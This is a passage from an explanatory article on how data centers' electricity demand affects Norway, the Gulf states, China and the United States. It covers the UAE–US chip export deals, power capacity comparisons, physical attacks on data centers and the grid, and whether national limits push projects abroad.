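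Norwegian taxpayers also pay for some of the consequences. Since October 2025 the state has offered households a fixed price of 50 øre per kilowatt-hour, at a budgeted cost of nearly €1 billion through 2026. If data centers push up the market price, taxpayers will pay more to keep the household price fixed.

Foreign ownership of a data center has already caused controversy in the Netherlands. Meta planned a data center at Zeewolde that would have used about 1.4 TWh a year, and opponents objected to giving so much Dutch wind power to an American social media company. Meta dropped the project in 2022, and national limits on hyperscale sites followed.

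At Zeewolde, opponents objected to how the power was used and who profited from it. Suspicion about Chinese ownership, as when Nammo's chief executive hinted at a motive behind the TikTok site, adds a claim about intent that is much harder to test. It can also distract from the practical problem, since an American or Norwegian tenant would have taken the same 150 MW.

### Electricity in exchange for chips

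Gulf states, by contrast, have invited foreign users in. They have land, gas, sunshine and money, while American AI companies are short of power at home. But the Gulf states lack advanced chips, and the United States controls who may buy them.

In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and the United States announced a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 would build the data centers, and American companies would operate many of them. The first gigawatt is for Stargate UAE, a project of OpenAI and several partners. For comparison, the four reactors at Barakah, the UAE's only nuclear plant, can supply 5.6 GW.

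Reuters reported that month that a preliminary agreement would let the Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies building there. Each of the newest chips needs just under 2 kilowatts, including cooling, so imports at that limit would add about 1 GW of demand a year and take around five years to fill the campus. The Emirates also promised to finance data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates.

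The licenses have come more slowly than the announcements. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or the equivalent, each for G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, subject to security and reporting conditions. Each company's chips would draw about 70 MW. The United States can release chips in stages and watch how the buyer behaves, while the host has to build the power plants well in advance. This puts the United States in a stronger position than the host, at least until another country can sell comparable chips.

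A new American rule extends this control to the host's customers. Since November 19, 2026, exporters have needed licenses for advanced AI chips used in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). Chinese developers had been renting Nvidia chips abroad, including in Malaysia, without having to import them.

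This matters for countries that hoped cheap power alone would attract data centers. A site in Johor may have land and a substation, but an owner who planned to rent to Chinese companies now needs American permission or a different tenant. Some hosts may turn to Chinese chips, though Chinese makers have few to spare.

### Does China's power threaten the American lead?

The United States has most of the world's AI computing, but China has far more electricity. The table uses rounded 2025 figures from China's National Energy Administration and the US Energy Information Administration.

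| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | about 10,400 TWh | about 4,200 TWh |
| Growth in use over 2024 | about 500 TWh | about 100 TWh |
| New generating capacity | about 540 GW | about 53 GW |
| Record peak demand | about 1,510 GW | about 760 GW |
| Capacity without wind, solar and batteries | about 2,050 GW | just under 1,000 GW |

China's growth in a single year was about as large as the consumption of every data center in the world.

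China's advantage over the United States in power supply is that it builds about ten times as much generating capacity a year and its coal plants stand idle almost half the time. The reserve margins that analysts often cite, 80% to 100% for China and about 15% for American regions, probably count different things. Without wind, solar and batteries, China's plants exceed its record peak demand by about 36%, and American plants exceed theirs by about 25% to 30%. Neither figure shows whether the lines can carry the power where developers want it.

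*Powering America's Future with Affordable, Reliable Electricity*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, makes a case for concern. It starts from estimates that AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year while efficiency has improved by a factor of about 1.5, which implies that power demand would more than double every year. On that path, American AI would need 188 GW by 2028, a quarter of the country's record peak demand, and the grid could not keep up.

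The researchers call this an illustrative stress test. The Energy Department's midpoint assumption for data center growth is 50 GW by 2030. The think tank also argues that the United States should copy China by building firm power, meaning plants that can run on demand, rather than wind and solar. China is still building coal and nuclear plants, but wind and solar made up about four fifths of the capacity it added in 2025.

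Cheap power gives China little cost advantage in AI because electricity is a small part of the total cost. For each megawatt-hour used, the computers and buildings cost roughly $1,000, so power at $80 makes up about 7% of the total. Even if Chinese electricity were free, an American developer would not be far behind on cost. This common argument is weaker against the claim that American developers can't get connected to the grid, because electricity's small share of the cost doesn't help a company that is waiting for a substation.

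The evidence that chips limit China before power does is stronger. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Those chips would need 300 MW, at about 1.5 kilowatts each with their supporting equipment. China added that much generating capacity about every five hours. Output has probably risen since, but even ten times as many chips would need only 3 GW.

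Chinese developers' behavior also supports this explanation, since they went abroad for computing although they had plenty of power at home. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all its overseas computing. The think tank's figures are consistent with this too. By one estimate it cites, the United States has about 74.5% of the total performance of the AI supercomputers in a large dataset, on a grid less than half the size of China's.

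Power shortages probably haven't reduced the United States' lead in AI yet, but that could change. Abundant power lets China use less efficient chips, which is why its local governments have discounted electricity for sites that use them. If Chinese factories learn to make several million of these chips a year, or if Washington relaxes its chip export controls, the speed at which each country can connect new sites would matter much more, and a power shortage would reduce the US lead.

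### Attacks on data centers and on the grid

Concentrating AI in a few large campuses also creates targets. On March 1, 2026, during Iran's war with the United States and Israel, drones hit two Amazon data centers in the Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, power interruptions, and water damage from firefighting. In April, Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened the Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi in response to American threats against Iranian power plants.

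These strikes hit the buildings themselves, so they are weak evidence about the grid. But they weaken the Gulf's appeal as a place to avoid a five-year wait for power. Developers there now have to consider air defense and insurance, and a power plant built next to the servers offers no protection from such strikes.

An attack in Germany shows more directly how vulnerable the grid is. On January 3, 2026, arsonists burned high-voltage cables in southwest Berlin, and about 45,000 households lost power, some for several days. Far-left militants claimed responsibility in a letter that objected, among other things, to the electricity AI consumes. Because data centers usually have backup generators and households do not, an attack on the grid meant to hurt technology companies will mostly hurt nearby residents.

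Data centers can also make a small fault worse. In July 2024, a fault on one line in northern Virginia made the voltage dip several times, and about 60 data centers switched to backup power almost at once. The grid lost 1,500 MW of demand, and operators had to cut generation quickly to keep it stable. The fault was accidental, but a saboteur could cause one like it.

The Nordic countries are preparing for sabotage. Norwegian grid companies have to plan for several simultaneous attacks, as Teige reported. NVE tightened its preparedness rules on July 1, 2026, after a study warned that the Nordic region had no joint security strategy for its energy system (Hole (2026), in *Norge skjerper beredskapen*). In October NVE warned that more data centers could weaken the country's ability to handle crises (Berge (2026), in *Må få kontroll på datasentrene*). NVE's warning seems right for a country with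 thin reserves, unless the data centers agree to switch off before other users.

### Do limits in one country send projects to another?

In May 2026 NVE, Norway's energy directorate, warned that limits in Denmark, Sweden, the Netherlands and Ireland could make Norway more attractive to data centers and put more pressure on its grid. If so, Denmark's pause would have raised demand in a country that supplies Denmark with power.

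Grid capacity reserved for Norwegian data centers rose from 3,500 MW in March, when Denmark paused new connections, to about 4,200 MW in October. Most of the increase probably came from companies that had chosen Norway before the Danish pause, because a developer needs land and plans before it can reserve capacity in Norway, and few could have prepared a project from scratch in seven months.

Rules are only one factor in where developers build. Øvrebø noted that most applicants want to build in southern Norway, where power is most expensive, because workers and fiber connections are easier to find there. Companies that pass up cheaper power a few hundred kilometers north may not cross a border for a faster permit either, unless the delay is long.

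How easily a project can move abroad depends on what it does. Companies can train a model almost anywhere with power and chips, but a bank's records may have to stay in the country, and a service that answers users works better near them. Limits are most likely to push the largest AI sites abroad, and countries with spare power and American permission to buy the chips are best placed to receive them.
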